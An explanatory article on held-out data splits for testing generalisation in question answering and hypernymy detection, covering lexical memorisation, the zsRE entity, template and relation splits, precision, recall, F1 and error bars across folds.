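# Testing generalisation to unseen entities, question templates and relations with held-out splits

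## Facts, question templates and held-out data

A held-out split divides a dataset so that a system cannot pass the test on memory alone. The designer picks a property that several examples share, such as the person they are about, and keeps every example with a chosen value of that property for testing only. In question answering, researchers use such splits to test whether a system trained on questions about some people, in some wordings and about some types of fact can also handle others. A system can score well on a test whose names, phrases or sentences appeared in its training data, but that score is a poor guide to how it will do on new questions.

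### Facts and the questions about them

*Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its dataset of questions with Alan Turing and Steve Jobs. Each is an entity, which is any particular person, place, work or thing that a question is about. A relation is a type of fact that links two things. For example, occupation links a person to a job, and educated_at links a person to a school. A fact triple combines an entity, a relation and an answer, as in (Steve Jobs, occupation, businessman) or (Alan Turing, educated_at, Princeton).

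Large public databases store facts in this form. Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia, calls the parts of a triple item, property and value, according to Library Carpentry's *Reference*. The same entity and relation can have more than one answer. For example, the sentence "Steve Jobs was an American businessman, inventor, and industrial designer" supports three occupation triples.

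A question template is a wording for a relation with a slot for the entity. For occupation, two templates are "What did x do for a living?" and "What is x's job?". For educated_at, two are "In which university did x study?" and "What is x's alma mater?". Replacing x with "Alan Turing" turns each template into an ordinary question. Templates save work because a person writes each one once and it can be used for every entity that has the relation, though the wording may not quite fit all of them. For educated_at, Levy and colleagues also list "Where did x graduate from?", which suits Turing, who took a doctorate at Princeton, but not Steve Jobs, who dropped out of Reed College.

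A test on unseen entities makes sense only if something other than the training examples provides the fact. In a reading task, such as the dataset of Levy and colleagues, the fact comes from a sentence given with the question. The system has to pick the answer out of the sentence or report that the sentence contains none, so it can reasonably answer a question about someone absent from its training data. Without a sentence, the system has only what it learned earlier, and it can't work out where Jobs went to college from facts about Turing. For a modern language model, the fact often comes from pretraining, the first training on a very large body of text. "Seen" and "unseen" therefore always refer to a particular step of training, since Jobs may be absent from the question-answering examples but appear often in the pretraining text.

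### Training, development and test data

Developers usually divide a dataset into three parts. They use the training data to adjust the system's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. They use the development data to choose between versions of the system, for example to decide how long to train. They leave the test data untouched until the end. The chapter *Logistic Regression* in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) sets out this procedure. Developers need a separate development set because if they repeatedly check the test score and keep whatever raises it, they end up fitting the system to the test.

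A developer can learn very little from a model's score on its training data. A program that stores each training question and its answer in a table, then looks questions up, scores 100% on that data but returns nothing when asked for the job of anyone who is not in the table.

A single division into training and test data also involves luck, as the test part may happen to be easy. The usual remedy is cross-validation. The developer cuts the data into, say, ten equal parts, trains ten systems that each leave out a different part, tests each system on the part it left out, and averages the ten scores. Researchers also call each of these divisions a fold, although the textbook uses the word for the parts. Folds matter more for held-out splits than for ordinary ones because, if a dataset has only a few dozen relations, the choice of which ones to test on makes a real difference.

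### Eight questions, divided four ways

A random split, the usual way to make a test set, assigns each example to training or test by chance, regardless of what the examples have in common. Two entities, two relations and two templates per relation give eight questions, which is enough to compare a random split with the alternatives. The table leaves out development data and gives one answer per question.

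| | Question | Answer | Random split | Entity held out | Template held out | Relation held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What did Alan Turing do for a living? | mathematician | train | train | train | train |
| 2 | What is Alan Turing's job? | mathematician | **test** | train | **test** | train |
| 3 | In which university did Alan Turing study? | Princeton | train | train | train | **test** |
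| 4 | What is Alan Turing's alma mater? | Princeton | train | train | **test** | **test** |
| 5 | What did Steve Jobs do for a living? | businessman | **test** | **test** | train | train |
| 6 | What is Steve Jobs's job? | businessman | train | **test** | **test** | train |
| 7 | In which university did Steve Jobs study? | Reed College | **test** | **test** | train | **test** |
| 8 | What is Steve Jobs's alma mater? | Reed College | **test** | **test** | **test** | **test** |

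Under the random split, the training data contain both people, both relations and all four templates. They even contain the answers to questions 2 and 5, because question 1 gives Turing's job and question 6 gives Jobs's. The only tested fact missing from the training data is that Jobs attended Reed College.

| Split | Entities in the test | Relations in the test | Templates in the test | Fact triples in the test |
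|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | seen | seen | seen | seen for 2 of 4 questions |
| Entity held out | unseen | seen | seen | unseen |
| Template held out | seen | seen | unseen | seen |
| Relation held out | seen | unseen | unseen | unseen |

Holding out a relation also holds out its templates, since each template belongs to one relation. This is the hardest of these tests because the system has to understand a question about education after training only on questions about jobs. Holding out a template changes much less, because every fact in the test also appears in the training data under another wording. A system that has memorised two facts about Turing only needs to tell a question about work from a question about school. Using training data to answer test questions in this way is leakage if the split was meant to prevent it. In a reading task, the training and test sets can also share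 the sentences that contain the answers.

The random draw in the table is typical. There are 70 ways to choose four test questions out of eight, and 64 put at least one fact on both sides of the split. Only two separate Turing from Jobs completely. Having more questions per person makes the problem worse. Suppose each person has ten questions and a random split sends 80% of all questions to training. For a test question about Jobs, the chance that the nine other questions about him all land in the test set too is 0.2 to the ninth power, or about one in two million. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes this problem in ScientistQA, a real dataset with several questions per person, where an ordinary split leaves the same people on both sides.

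The way data is split can change scores considerably. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared scores from random splits with scores on newly drawn samples of similar text for seven language tasks. Scores were higher with random splits on all seven. The gap was widest on a task that involves detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have been swapped. A classifier built on the language model BERT removed about 80% of a random guesser's errors with random splits, but 45% on new text. Some of that drop may be because the new sentences came from a different collection of books, though a user would probably expect the system to handle both.

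Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, a software library for making non-random splits, give the usual explanation that a random split tends to put similar examples in the training and test data, so a system can do well by staying close to its training examples. On a toy problem of sorting points into two crescents, the same classifier got 98% right under a random split and between 59% and 91% under five splits designed to make the test data unlike the training data. These splits differ somewhat from holding out an entity such as Steve Jobs, because some of the library's methods deliberately put outliers in the test data, and outliers may be hard for any system, however it was trained.

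### Precision, recall and F1

In a reading task, some sentences do not contain the answer, so plain accuracy can mislead. If half of the questions have no answer in their sentence, a system that always reports "no answer" is right half the time and useless. Researchers use precision and recall instead, which Levy and colleagues define for this task as follows:

precision = correct answers ÷ answers the system gave

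recall = correct answers ÷ questions that have an answer

Take a test of 100 questions, of which 50 have an answer in the sentence. The system gives 40 answers and 30 of them are correct. Its precision is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 and its recall is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For this system F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67, close to the ordinary average of 0.675. The harmonic mean differs more from the ordinary average when precision and recall are far apart. A system that answers only one question, and answers it correctly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02. The ordinary average of these is 0.51, but F1 is 0.04. *Logistic Regression* notes that the harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values, so a system cannot make up for terrible recall by being very cautious.

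### The seen-unseen gap

The number that held-out tests are after is a difference between two scores:

seen-unseen gap = score on seen items − score on unseen items

Suppose the 100 questions above used an unseen template, and the same system scores an F1 of 0.80 on questions with templates from its training data. The gap is 0.80 − 0.67 = 0.13, or 13 points. Some researchers instead report the gap as a share of the score on seen templates, which gives about 17%, so readers may want to check which measure a paper uses.

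The gap between random-split and held-out scores should also be compared with how much scores vary from one split to another. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) gives a small example from outside language, a system that recognises people's physical activities from motion sensors. With a random split, which could put recordings of one person in both the training and test data, the system reached an F1 of 0.967, averaged over the activities. When all recordings of the test people were held out, it reached 0.935, with a spread of ±0.034 across five folds. The gap of 0.032 is in the expected direction but is about as large as the spread, so this result alone is weak evidence that new people were harder for the system.

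Even a large and stable gap can have more than one cause. It helps to write it as a sum:

gap = difference in difficulty + cost of novelty

The effect of novelty is how much better the system would have done on the unseen items if it had trained on others of the same kind. Any gap between seen and unseen items that would still remain is due to a difference in difficulty. The sentence about Jobs lists three occupations. If the sentence about Turing lists only one, a system might do worse on Jobs because there is more to find, even with plenty of training data about Jobs.

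A paired comparison is the cleanest way to separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. The researcher scores the same test items twice and changes only one property. This is easy for templates, where "What is Steve Jobs's job?" can be replaced with "What did Steve Jobs do for a living?" while the sentence and the answer stay the same. Difficulty can still differ if one wording is clearer, but the difference is much smaller. Entities are harder to swap, since replacing Jobs with Turing usually means a different sentence and a different answer. Relations cannot be swapped this way, because changing a question about education into one about work changes the answer. The researcher instead has to train a second system with the relation included and compare the two systems on the same questions.

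For any held-out test, we should ask whether novelty caused any drop in score on unseen items and, if there was no drop, whether the system has learned the general rule.

When accuracy does not drop on a held-out split, the result is at least as easy to misread as a large drop. Larson and Shah tried one of their splits on SST-2, a dataset of sentences labelled as positive or negative. The training and test sentences were so different that a second classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, but accuracy did not drop. The sentences averaged 7.2 words on one side of the split and 15.3 on the other, and the system was about equally accurate on short and long sentences, so the difference did not matter for the task.

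The Turing and Jobs questions allow a subtler version of this. A system could learn to return whatever word follows a nationality, giving "mathematician" for "Turing was an English mathematician" and "businessman" for the sentence about Jobs. Its score on occupation questions would hardly fall when tested on people absent from its training data, provided their sentences followed the same pattern. It would still not have learned what an occupation is, and it would give the same answers if asked where these people studied.

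## 2015 to 2016: Random splits reward memorised words

Much of the case against random splits comes from a simpler task than question answering. A system must decide whether the first of two words names a kind of the second, as in (cat, animal). Linguists call this relation hypernymy, and "animal" is the category word of the pair. As an example of the task's practical use, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, point out that knowing Tom Cruise is an actor helps a system answer "which actors are involved in Scientology?".

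Systems of the time usually represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Developers joined the two vectors of each word pair end to end, or subtracted one from the other, and trained a classifier on a few thousand pairs with known answers to output yes or no. These classifiers did well on random splits.

### Lexical memorisation

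Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, found that such classifiers mostly learned which single words tend to be category names, and learned little about how two words relate. (Omer Levy also led the 2017 reading dataset with the Turing and Jobs questions. In this section, "Levy and colleagues" means the 2015 study.)

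Suppose the training data contain (cat, animal), (dog, animal) and (cow, animal), all with the answer yes. A classifier can fit these by answering yes whenever the second word is "animal". If the test pairs are (horse, animal), (pig, animal) and (table, animal), the classifier answers yes to all three and gets two right without using the first word. Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorisation. A random split rewards it because "animal" appears in both the training and test sets, usually in true pairs.

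To see how well classifiers could score by memorisation alone, they trained them on only the identity of the second word, as a label with no information about its meaning. They then added the word vectors and trained again. The table gives the F1 scores on random splits of five datasets. The "always yes" column is calculated from the number of true pairs in each dataset.

| Dataset | Pairs | Always yes | Label of second word only | Word vectors added |
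|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS (everyday nouns) | 14,547 | 0.17 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Medical nouns | 12,602 | 0.14 | 0.302 | 0.370 |
| Similar nouns | 2,940 | 0.46 | 0.346 | 0.437 |
| WordNet categories | 2,770 | 0.67 | 0.638 | 0.802 |
| Mixed relations | 1,692 | 0.70 | 0.644 | 0.747 |

On BLESS, the score was nearly perfect without the vectors, and adding them did not improve it. Memorisation also explains the results on the medical nouns fairly well. I put less weight on the other three datasets, where the label-only classifier did worse than a program that answers yes to everything. On the WordNet pairs, the vectors added 16 points, so the classifiers had learned something beyond the labels there.

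### Why the classifiers could not compare two words

Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, write out what a linear classifier does with two joined vectors. For a first word x and a second word y, it computes

score(x, y) = a·x + b·y

where a and b are lists of learned weights, and it answers yes if the score is above zero. One term depends on the first word and the other on the second, but no term depends on both. It follows that

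score(cat, animal) + score(table, furniture) = score(cat, furniture) + score(table, animal)

because both sides add up the same four terms. If the classifier accepts the two true pairs, the left side is positive, so it must also accept at least one of the false pairs on the right. More training data cannot fix this. Subtracting the vectors doesn't help either, since the score still splits into one term per word.

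Levy and colleagues tested this by recombining the words of true test pairs into mismatched ones such as (banana, animal). A good classifier would reject nearly all of these. Across their datasets and settings, classifiers accepted mismatched pairs at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted true pairs. A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would therefore also accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. They then built a classifier that used the similarity of the two words, which lowered the ratio to 0.618 but improved F1 only slightly.

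### A split with no shared words

Levy and colleagues' remedy is now called a lexical split. The researcher randomly divides the vocabulary into training words and test words, then keeps only the pairs whose words are both in the same set. If "cat" and "animal" are training words and "table" and "furniture" are test words, (cat, animal) goes to training and (table, furniture) to test. The researcher has to discard (table, animal) because it has one word from each set.

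Splitting by word discards every pair whose two words land on opposite sides of the split. If a share p of the words goes to training, and the two words of a pair land independently, the share of pairs kept is p² + (1 − p)². An even division keeps half of the pairs, and Levy and colleagues lost about half of each dataset.

Shwartz and colleagues kept 28,295 of 70,679 pairs, or 40%. They lost more because they divided the words three ways, into training, test and development data. They wanted roughly 70% of the surviving pairs in training, 25% in test and 5% in development. The number of pairs that survive in each part depends on the square of that part's share of the words, so the words have to be split about 54/32/14. That split would keep about 41% of the pairs (0.54² + 0.32² + 0.14² ≈ 0.41).

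Levy and colleagues had taken their development data from the training side, so the two sets shared words. Shwartz and colleagues noticed that this partly defeats the purpose of the split, because settings that favour memorising get the best development scores and the developer picks a system that then does badly on the test. Using separate words for development favours systems that cope with new words.

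### Scores under both splits

With the lexical split, the best F1 on BLESS among the existing methods that Levy and colleagues tested fell from 0.960 to 0.665. On the other four datasets, it fell by only 3 to 5 points, but these small drops don't fully measure what the classifiers failed to learn. Even with test words that were all new, a classifier that received only the second word's vector came within 5 points of the best one on four of the five datasets, so the classifiers still made little use of the information in the first word.

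Roller and Erk found a likely reason. Among the contexts that counted most in a trained classifier, they found many phrases like "animals such as cats". A word that often comes before "such as" is probably a category word, whether or not it was in the training pairs. The classifier can therefore recognise "vehicle" as a category word it never saw in training, and will then accept (banana, vehicle). A lexical split stops a classifier from reusing particular words, but not from using these contexts to recognise category words.

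Shwartz and colleagues compared several systems under both splits. Their own system, HypeNET, combines word vectors with the phrases that link the two words in Wikipedia, such as "X is a Y". Another, SLQS, is a formula that compares how general the two words' contexts are.

| System | Random split F1 | Lexical split F1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNET, phrases and vectors | 0.901 | 0.700 | 20.1 |
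| HypeNET, phrases only | 0.761 | 0.660 | 10.1 |
| Best classifier on vectors only | 0.746 | 0.637 | 10.9 |
| SLQS | 0.589 | 0.464 | 12.5 |

SLQS (last row) does not train on the pairs, apart from two settings that the researchers tuned on development data, so it cannot have memorised "animal". Its score still dropped more than the vector classifier's. Either the lexical test set was harder or the settings were worse, and either could also explain part of the drop for the other systems.

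Shwartz and colleagues attribute HypeNET's drop to having fewer training examples under the lexical split, rather than to memorisation. The system learned specific phrases such as "X is Y published", which suits magazines, under the random split, but only the general "X is Y", which also matches "chocolate is a big problem", under the lexical split. On this account, the lexical split made the system itself worse by reducing its training set from 49,475 pairs to 20,335.

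### Differences between test sets

*HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) provides 2,616 word pairs with both a random and a lexical split. The lexical split keeps 1,487 of the pairs. At least ten people rated each pair from 0 to 10 for how far the first word is a type of the second. In one example of memorisation, two trained models gave (mammal, animal) 7.14 and 7.43 and (plant, animal) 6.95 and 7.39, whereas people gave the pairs 10 and 0.13.

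HyperLex also shows how much two test sets from the same data can differ. Verbs make up 17% of the pairs in the random test set and 26% in the lexical one. Vulić and colleagues tested several methods without training them on the pairs, scoring each by how closely its ranking matched the human one, where 1 is a perfect match. A rule based on word frequency scored 0.299 on the random test set and 0.199 on the lexical one. A measure based on distance in WordNet, a database of word meanings, scored higher on the lexical test set, with 0.255 against 0.189. So a difference of this size between a trained system's scores on the two splits would be weak evidence of memorisation.

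Roller and Erk found that results could vary considerably when they redrew a lexical split with a different random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. A few category words appear in many pairs, so a lot probably depends on which side they land. Their answer was to use 20 folds:

1. They divided all the first words into 20 groups.
2. For each group, they tested on every pair whose first word was in it. If "car" is in the group, (car, vehicle) and (car, truck) are test pairs.
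3. They trained on every pair that contained none of the test words in either position, so no training pair could include "car", "vehicle" or "truck".
4. They averaged the F1 scores over the 20 folds.

This way every pair appears in a test set exactly once, so none is permanently discarded. But the training sets vary a lot in size, because a fold whose test pairs include a very common category word loses many training pairs.

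### The case for a random split

Shwartz and colleagues also argue for keeping the random split. In practice, a new pair often contains at least one word the system has already seen. For example, someone adding newly discovered species to a database will need the category "animal" repeatedly. A system that has learned that "animal" is often a category word should use that knowledge. A lexical split removes it, along with more than half of the training pairs, and so tests a weaker system than anyone would want to use. They suspect that pairs of two unseen words are too rare to justify a lexical split. Vulić and colleagues repeat the argument, which is one reason they provide both splits.

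I think this argument is right about the words, but it leaves out the proportion of true pairs. Suppose nine out of ten test pairs with "animal" are true. A classifier that always accepts "animal" then has a precision of 0.9 on them. If a user runs it on every noun in a document, and one noun in twenty names an animal, its precision is 0.05, even though the word "animal" is just as familiar.

Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, found a drop of this kind. They trained a classifier to recognise pairs of a whole and its part, such as (airplane, cockpit), then added an equal number of random word pairs to the test data. The classifier found 96% of the true pairs, but its precision was 0.13.

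To correct this, they added reversed true pairs to the training data, along with pairs whose second word had been replaced by another from the same relation, and labelled them all as false. A word like "cockpit" then appears in both true and false pairs, so memorising it helps much less. Precision rose to 0.95, while recall fell from 0.96 to 0.84. On a lexical split, the ordinary classifier's precision also fell quickly as they added random pairs, while the precision of the classifier trained on the extra false pairs fell much less.

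A random split therefore measures how well a system judges new pairs of mostly familiar words, if true and false pairs come in the same proportions as in training, while a lexical split measures how well it judges pairs in which both words are new to it. Researchers can add mismatched pairs such as (banana, animal) to either split to test more directly whether the system compares the two words.

A baseline given only the second word of each pair is also useful. Vu and Shwartz (2018), in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, used one on BLESS with a random split, a lexical split and a split that held out a whole topic at a time. They consider the third the most realistic, because under a lexical split a classifier can still benefit from new words whose vectors resemble those of training words. The table shows F1 for linear classifiers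 that sort pairs into six relations.

| Split | Second word only | Both words | Both words and their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.895 |
| Lexical | 0.699 | 0.706 | 0.745 |
| Topic held out | 0.709 | 0.699 | 0.770 |

Adding the first word made almost no difference under any of the three splits. The last column adds the element-wise product of the two vectors, which gives the classifier the missing term that depends on both words, and this helped under every split.

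### Lexical splits after 2016

Researchers soon applied the method to named entities. *Instantiation* (2018) concerns pairs such as (George Washington, President of the United States). If that pair is in a test fold, the paper removes every pair containing either name from the training and development data. Other researchers later found that systems for extracting facts from text also memorise entity names.

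A system's performance drops less on new words if it gets information about them from another source. In *Term Definitions Help Hypernymy Detection* (2018), one baseline's performance dropped by 11.5% from a random to a lexical split, while the performance of systems that also received dictionary definitions mostly changed by 2 to 3%.

Researchers still use lexical splits with large language models. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Gemma-2-2B to be more consistent between two tasks: completing "A poodle is a kind of" and judging whether a poodle is a mammal. The correlation between its scores on the two tasks was 0.942 with a random split and 0.933 when training and test shared no words. Before this training, the correlations on the same two test sets were 0.764 and 0.759, so the sets were about equally hard and the new words lowered the correlation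 very little.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained and tested a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, on sets that shared no words. The probe correctly identified up to 75% of the category pairs from Llama 3.1's activations. The test words were new only to the probe, since such common English words almost certainly appeared many times in Llama's pretraining data.

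## 2017: Building three splits from one dataset

A lexical split keeps training words separate from test words, but a question about a fact has more parts than a word pair. A system could have memorised its entity, its relation or its wording. In 2017 Omer Levy, who had led the study of lexical memorisation two years earlier, worked with Minjoon Seo, Eunsol Choi and Luke Zettlemoyer to build a dataset that allows a separate test for each. (From here on, "Levy and colleagues" means this team.) They built it by turning an older task, relation extraction, into question answering.

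### From relation extraction to questions

Relation extraction means finding facts in text and storing them as triples. The team used a version in which the system receives an entity, a relation and a sentence, and has to return every phrase in the sentence that completes the triple, or nothing if no phrase does.

Developers usually chose a list of relations in advance, gathered examples of each and trained a model on them. Levy and colleagues point out that such a model cannot extract a relation that was not on the list. It treats a relation such as occupation only as a label, and it cannot tell from a new label what to look for. A question such as "What is Steve Jobs's job?" consists of ordinary words that the system may have met elsewhere. A system that has learned to read questions might therefore handle a new relation as soon as someone writes a question for it, without any labelled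 examples. Researchers call this the zero-shot setting, and it is the reason for the relation split.

### Matching facts to sentences

The facts came from *WikiReading*, a dataset by Hewlett, Lacoste and colleagues (2016) at Google. They took the facts in Wikidata, merged all the answers for the same entity and relation, and attached the Wikipedia article about the entity. This gave them 18.58 million examples, each with a whole article and no indication of where in it the answer was. They found the exact answer in the article for only 45.6% of the examples. In one example, the question is which country the Folkart Towers are in, and the answer is "Turkey", but the article has "the Turkish city of Izmir".

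Levy and colleagues needed a single sentence for each fact, so they took the first sentence of the entity's article that contained both the entity and the answer. If one sentence contained several answers for the same entity and relation, as with Jobs's three occupations, they merged these into one example.

Researchers call this distant supervision, in which a database supplies the labels and nobody reads the sentences. It takes little effort but produces some wrong labels. If the first sentence to mention both Turing and Princeton described a lecture he gave there, for example, the procedure would accept it as evidence that he studied at Princeton. Holding out entities or relations does not remove these errors, because they occur in both the training and test data.

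### Collecting the templates

The team hired workers on a crowdsourcing website to write the questions, in two phases:

1. A worker saw four sentences for one relation, with the entity replaced by x and the answers underlined.
2. The worker wrote three different questions about x that had the underlined words as their answer in all four sentences.
3. Other workers received each question with real entities filled in, along with new sentences. They picked out the answer or marked the question as unanswerable.
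4. The team kept a template if these answers matched the database in a majority of cases, meaning at least six out of ten.

Showing four sentences forces the worker to be precise. For the relation country, one sentence described x as the capital of Mexico and the most populous city in North America. Either Mexico or North America could answer "Where is x?", but only Mexico answers "In which country is x?"

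To get varied wordings, the team used three sets of sentences per relation and three workers per set. They ran the first phase twice, once showing the name of the relation and once hiding it. This produced up to 54 templates per relation, of which about 40 were distinct on average.

They began with 178 relations. The check left 1,192 templates covering 120 of them, at a total cost of about $1,250. Filling the templates with entities produced more than 30 million examples.

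A relation has about ten templates on average, so the same fact typically appears about ten times in different words. A random split would therefore almost always put that fact in both the training and test sets.

### Questions without an answer

Most sentences that a fact-extraction system reads in real text do not contain the fact it is looking for, so it has to learn when to return nothing. Levy and colleagues therefore added over 2 million negative examples, each pairing a question with a sentence that does not answer it. They took a question about one relation and a sentence expressing another relation of the same entity, then checked that the sentence did not contain the answer. For instance, they could pair "What is Steve Jobs's alma mater?" with the sentence about his occupations.

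In the relation split, half of the examples are negative, according to Najafi and Fyshe (2023), in *Weakly-Supervised Questions for Zero-Shot Relation Extraction*.

Many of these negative examples are easy. The sentence about Jobs's occupations mentions no school, so a system can reject the alma mater question without understanding what the sentence says about Jobs. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, note that 65% of the 2017 negative examples contain no phrase of the right type to be an answer. For their own dataset, SQuAD 2.0, they paid workers to write unanswerable questions about paragraphs that did contain a plausible wrong answer. The best F1 on these questions was at least 15 points lower than on unanswerable questions generated by two automatic methods. Neither method was the one from 2017, but the result suggests that automatically generated negatives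 are generally easier than handwritten ones.

The second weakness matters more for the entity split. In every example, positive or negative, the sentence is about the entity in the question, so a system can ignore the name and look for a job whenever the question is about a job. Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, tested for this by pairing sentences with the same kind of question about someone else, such as "What is Alan Turing's job?" with the sentence about Jobs. The correct response is always to return nothing. A model trained on the entity split had an F1 of around 90% on its ordinary test set but correctly returned nothing for only 2% of these pairs.

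Mitchell and Riedel then replaced half of the negative training examples with mismatched ones of this kind, and accuracy rose to 73%. A model trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about whole paragraphs, reached 83% without any such examples. Mitchell and Riedel suggest that SQuAD's longer texts contain enough wrong candidates to train the model to match answers to the entity.

On the entity split, a system that ignores the entity's name would score almost as well on unseen entities as on seen ones. But if it were asked for Turing's occupation and given a sentence about Jobs's, it would answer with Jobs's occupation.

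### Holding out entities

The entity split is the simplest of the three:

1. Assign each entity at random to the training, development or test group.
2. Put every example in the group of the entity in its question.
3. Sample 1,000,000 training examples, 1,000 development examples and 10,000 test examples.

The relations and templates stay the same, but the entities change. The sentences also change, because each comes from the article about its entity.

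In the entity split, "unseen" applies only to the entity in the question, so the answer may still appear in the training data. Jobs, for example, could be the answer to a training question about who founded Apple. Common answers such as "businessman" will also recur, since they apply to many people. In WikiReading's own random split, 70% of the test answers also occur somewhere in the training data.

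### Holding out templates

For templates, Levy and colleagues made ten folds. Each fold works as follows:

1. For every relation, choose one template for the test set and another for the development set. The rest go to training.
2. Sample 1,000 examples for each training template, 10 for each development template and 50 for each test template.

This gives 966,000 training examples, 940 development examples and 4,700 test examples per fold.

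These counts imply that some relations were not used. With one test template per relation and 50 examples per template, the 4,700 test examples cover 94 relations. The development set also covers 94 (940 ÷ 10). The other 26 were probably left out because a relation needs at least three templates to have one each for training, development and test. The 966 training, 94 development and 94 test templates add up to 1,154 of the 1,192, which leaves 38 for those 26 relations. This fits the explanation, since 14 relations with one template and 12 with two would have 38 in total.

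The template split therefore covers the relations for which workers found several good wordings, and probably leaves out those that were hard to put into a question. Training also gives the system plenty of help with this split, because the 94 relations average about ten training templates each (966 ÷ 94). A system tested on the unseen template "What is x's job?" has already been trained on many other ways to ask about occupations.

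In the template split, the relation stays the same and only the question's wording has to be new. Entities and even whole facts can appear in both the training and test sets. To get a matching score on seen templates, the team copied each test set and replaced the held-out wording with wording from training.

### Holding out relations

The relation split, which Levy and colleagues describe as their main benchmark and the hardest of the three, also has ten folds:

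1. Divide the 120 relations into 84 for training, 12 for development and 24 for the test.
2. Move all the examples of a relation, with all its templates, to the same part. If educated_at is a test relation, training contains no examples of it in any wording.
3. Sample 10,000 examples for each training relation, 50 for each development relation and 500 for each test relation.

In the unseen-relation split, both the relation and the question wording are new. The type of answer is often new too, for example if no training relation has a school as its answer. The entities can stay the same, so the system may have trained on questions about Jobs's occupation before it is asked where he studied. All the sentences still come from Wikipedia.

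| Split | Folds | Training examples | Development examples | Test examples | Equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | none |
| Template | 10 | 966,000 | 940 | 4,700 | per template |
| Relation | 10 | 840,000 | 600 | 12,000 | per relation |

The sizes in the last two rows are for one fold. Najafi and Fyshe give 6,000 development examples per fold for the relation split, but 6,000 is the total for all ten folds.

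### Why sample equally

Some relations have far more facts than others. WikiReading has 867 relations, and the 20 most common make up 75% of its examples. The most common, "instance of", which links Paris to "city", for example, accounts for a fifth of the training data.

The test set has 500 questions for each of 24 relations, so each relation makes up about 4% of it. Without equal sampling, a few relations could fill most of the test set, and a system that did well on dates of birth and badly on everything else might get a good score. But with equal sampling, the score no longer predicts how often the system would be right on ordinary text, where some relations come up more often than others. For a test of generalisation to new relations, equal weights are probably the better choice.

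The template split balances relations only in the test set, where each relation has one template and therefore 50 questions. In training, a relation with three templates contributes 1,000 examples, while one with 20 contributes 18,000. Scores for two relations could therefore differ because of the amount of training data as well as the held-out wording. The entity split is sampled without balancing relations, so common ones probably count for more in its score.

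### Why 24 relations need ten folds

For measuring how a system handles new relations, a test set of 12,000 questions, with 500 for each of 24 relations, is closer to a sample of 24. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this problem affects any test whose questions come in related groups. The usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of the error due to the luck of which questions were drawn, assumes that the questions are independent. If a system tends to get all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, 500 questions from one group provide little more information than a single question. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the groups and 0.44 points without doing so.

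The effect could be much larger with 24 relations. Suppose a system answers 40% of the 12,000 questions correctly. If they were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 12,000) ≈ 0.0045, or 0.45 points.

Its accuracy may also vary between relations, because some new relations resemble those in training and others do not. If the standard deviation across relations is 20 points, the standard error is about 20 ÷ √24, or 4 points, roughly nine times as large. Asking 5,000 questions per relation instead of 500 would hardly reduce the standard error.

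Ten folds help because they test more relations. Their test sets have 240 places in total for 120 relations. If every relation were tested twice, the error from the choice of relations would fall to about 20 ÷ √120, or 1.8 points. This is a best case. The ten scores are also not independent, because two training sets of 84 relations drawn at random from the same 120 share about 59.

*KILT* (2020), a benchmark in which systems have to find their evidence in the whole of Wikipedia, includes a version of the 2017 data with only one random split, into 84 training, 12 development and 24 test relations. The development and test relations are all absent from training, so novelty alone should affect both sets equally. But the language model T5, answering without looking anything up, got 1.6% right on the development relations and 9.0% on the test relations. RAG, a system that searches Wikipedia first,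 did slightly better on the development relations, with 47.4% against 44.7%. With a single split, the choice of relations can therefore affect scores a great deal, and different choices can favour different systems.

A researcher with only one fold can still report a realistic margin of error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, estimates one by repeatedly resampling whole groups of questions instead of single questions and recording how much the score varies.

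### Later versions of the data

The files are still in use under several names, including zsRE, but some versions no longer have the original splits. The folds must stay separate because a relation tested in one fold is usually a training relation in another. Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, has a loading script, *qa_zre*, that joins the ten training files into one set and the ten test files into another. Its *Dataset Card for QaZre* so lists 8,400,000 training examples and 120,000 test examples, ten times the size of one fold.

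If the folds were drawn independently, a given test relation would have a 0.3 to the ninth power chance, or about 1 in 50,000, of being missing from all nine other training sets. Anyone who trains and tests on the joined folds is therefore almost certainly testing on relations seen in training.

*KILT* also dropped the negative examples, because a question with no answer in one sentence usually has an answer elsewhere in Wikipedia. It merged all the templates for the same entity and relation into one item, which left 147,909 training items, 3,724 development items and 4,966 test items.

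Researchers who study model editing, the changing of single facts in a trained language model, went further and removed the relation split. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) uses the dataset because people had written several wordings of each question, so it can test whether an edit carries over to a paraphrase. New relations would only have complicated this test, so the paper mixes the relations again, and the "zero-shot" in the name zsRE no longer applies. This version has 244,173 training examples and 27,644 validation examples.

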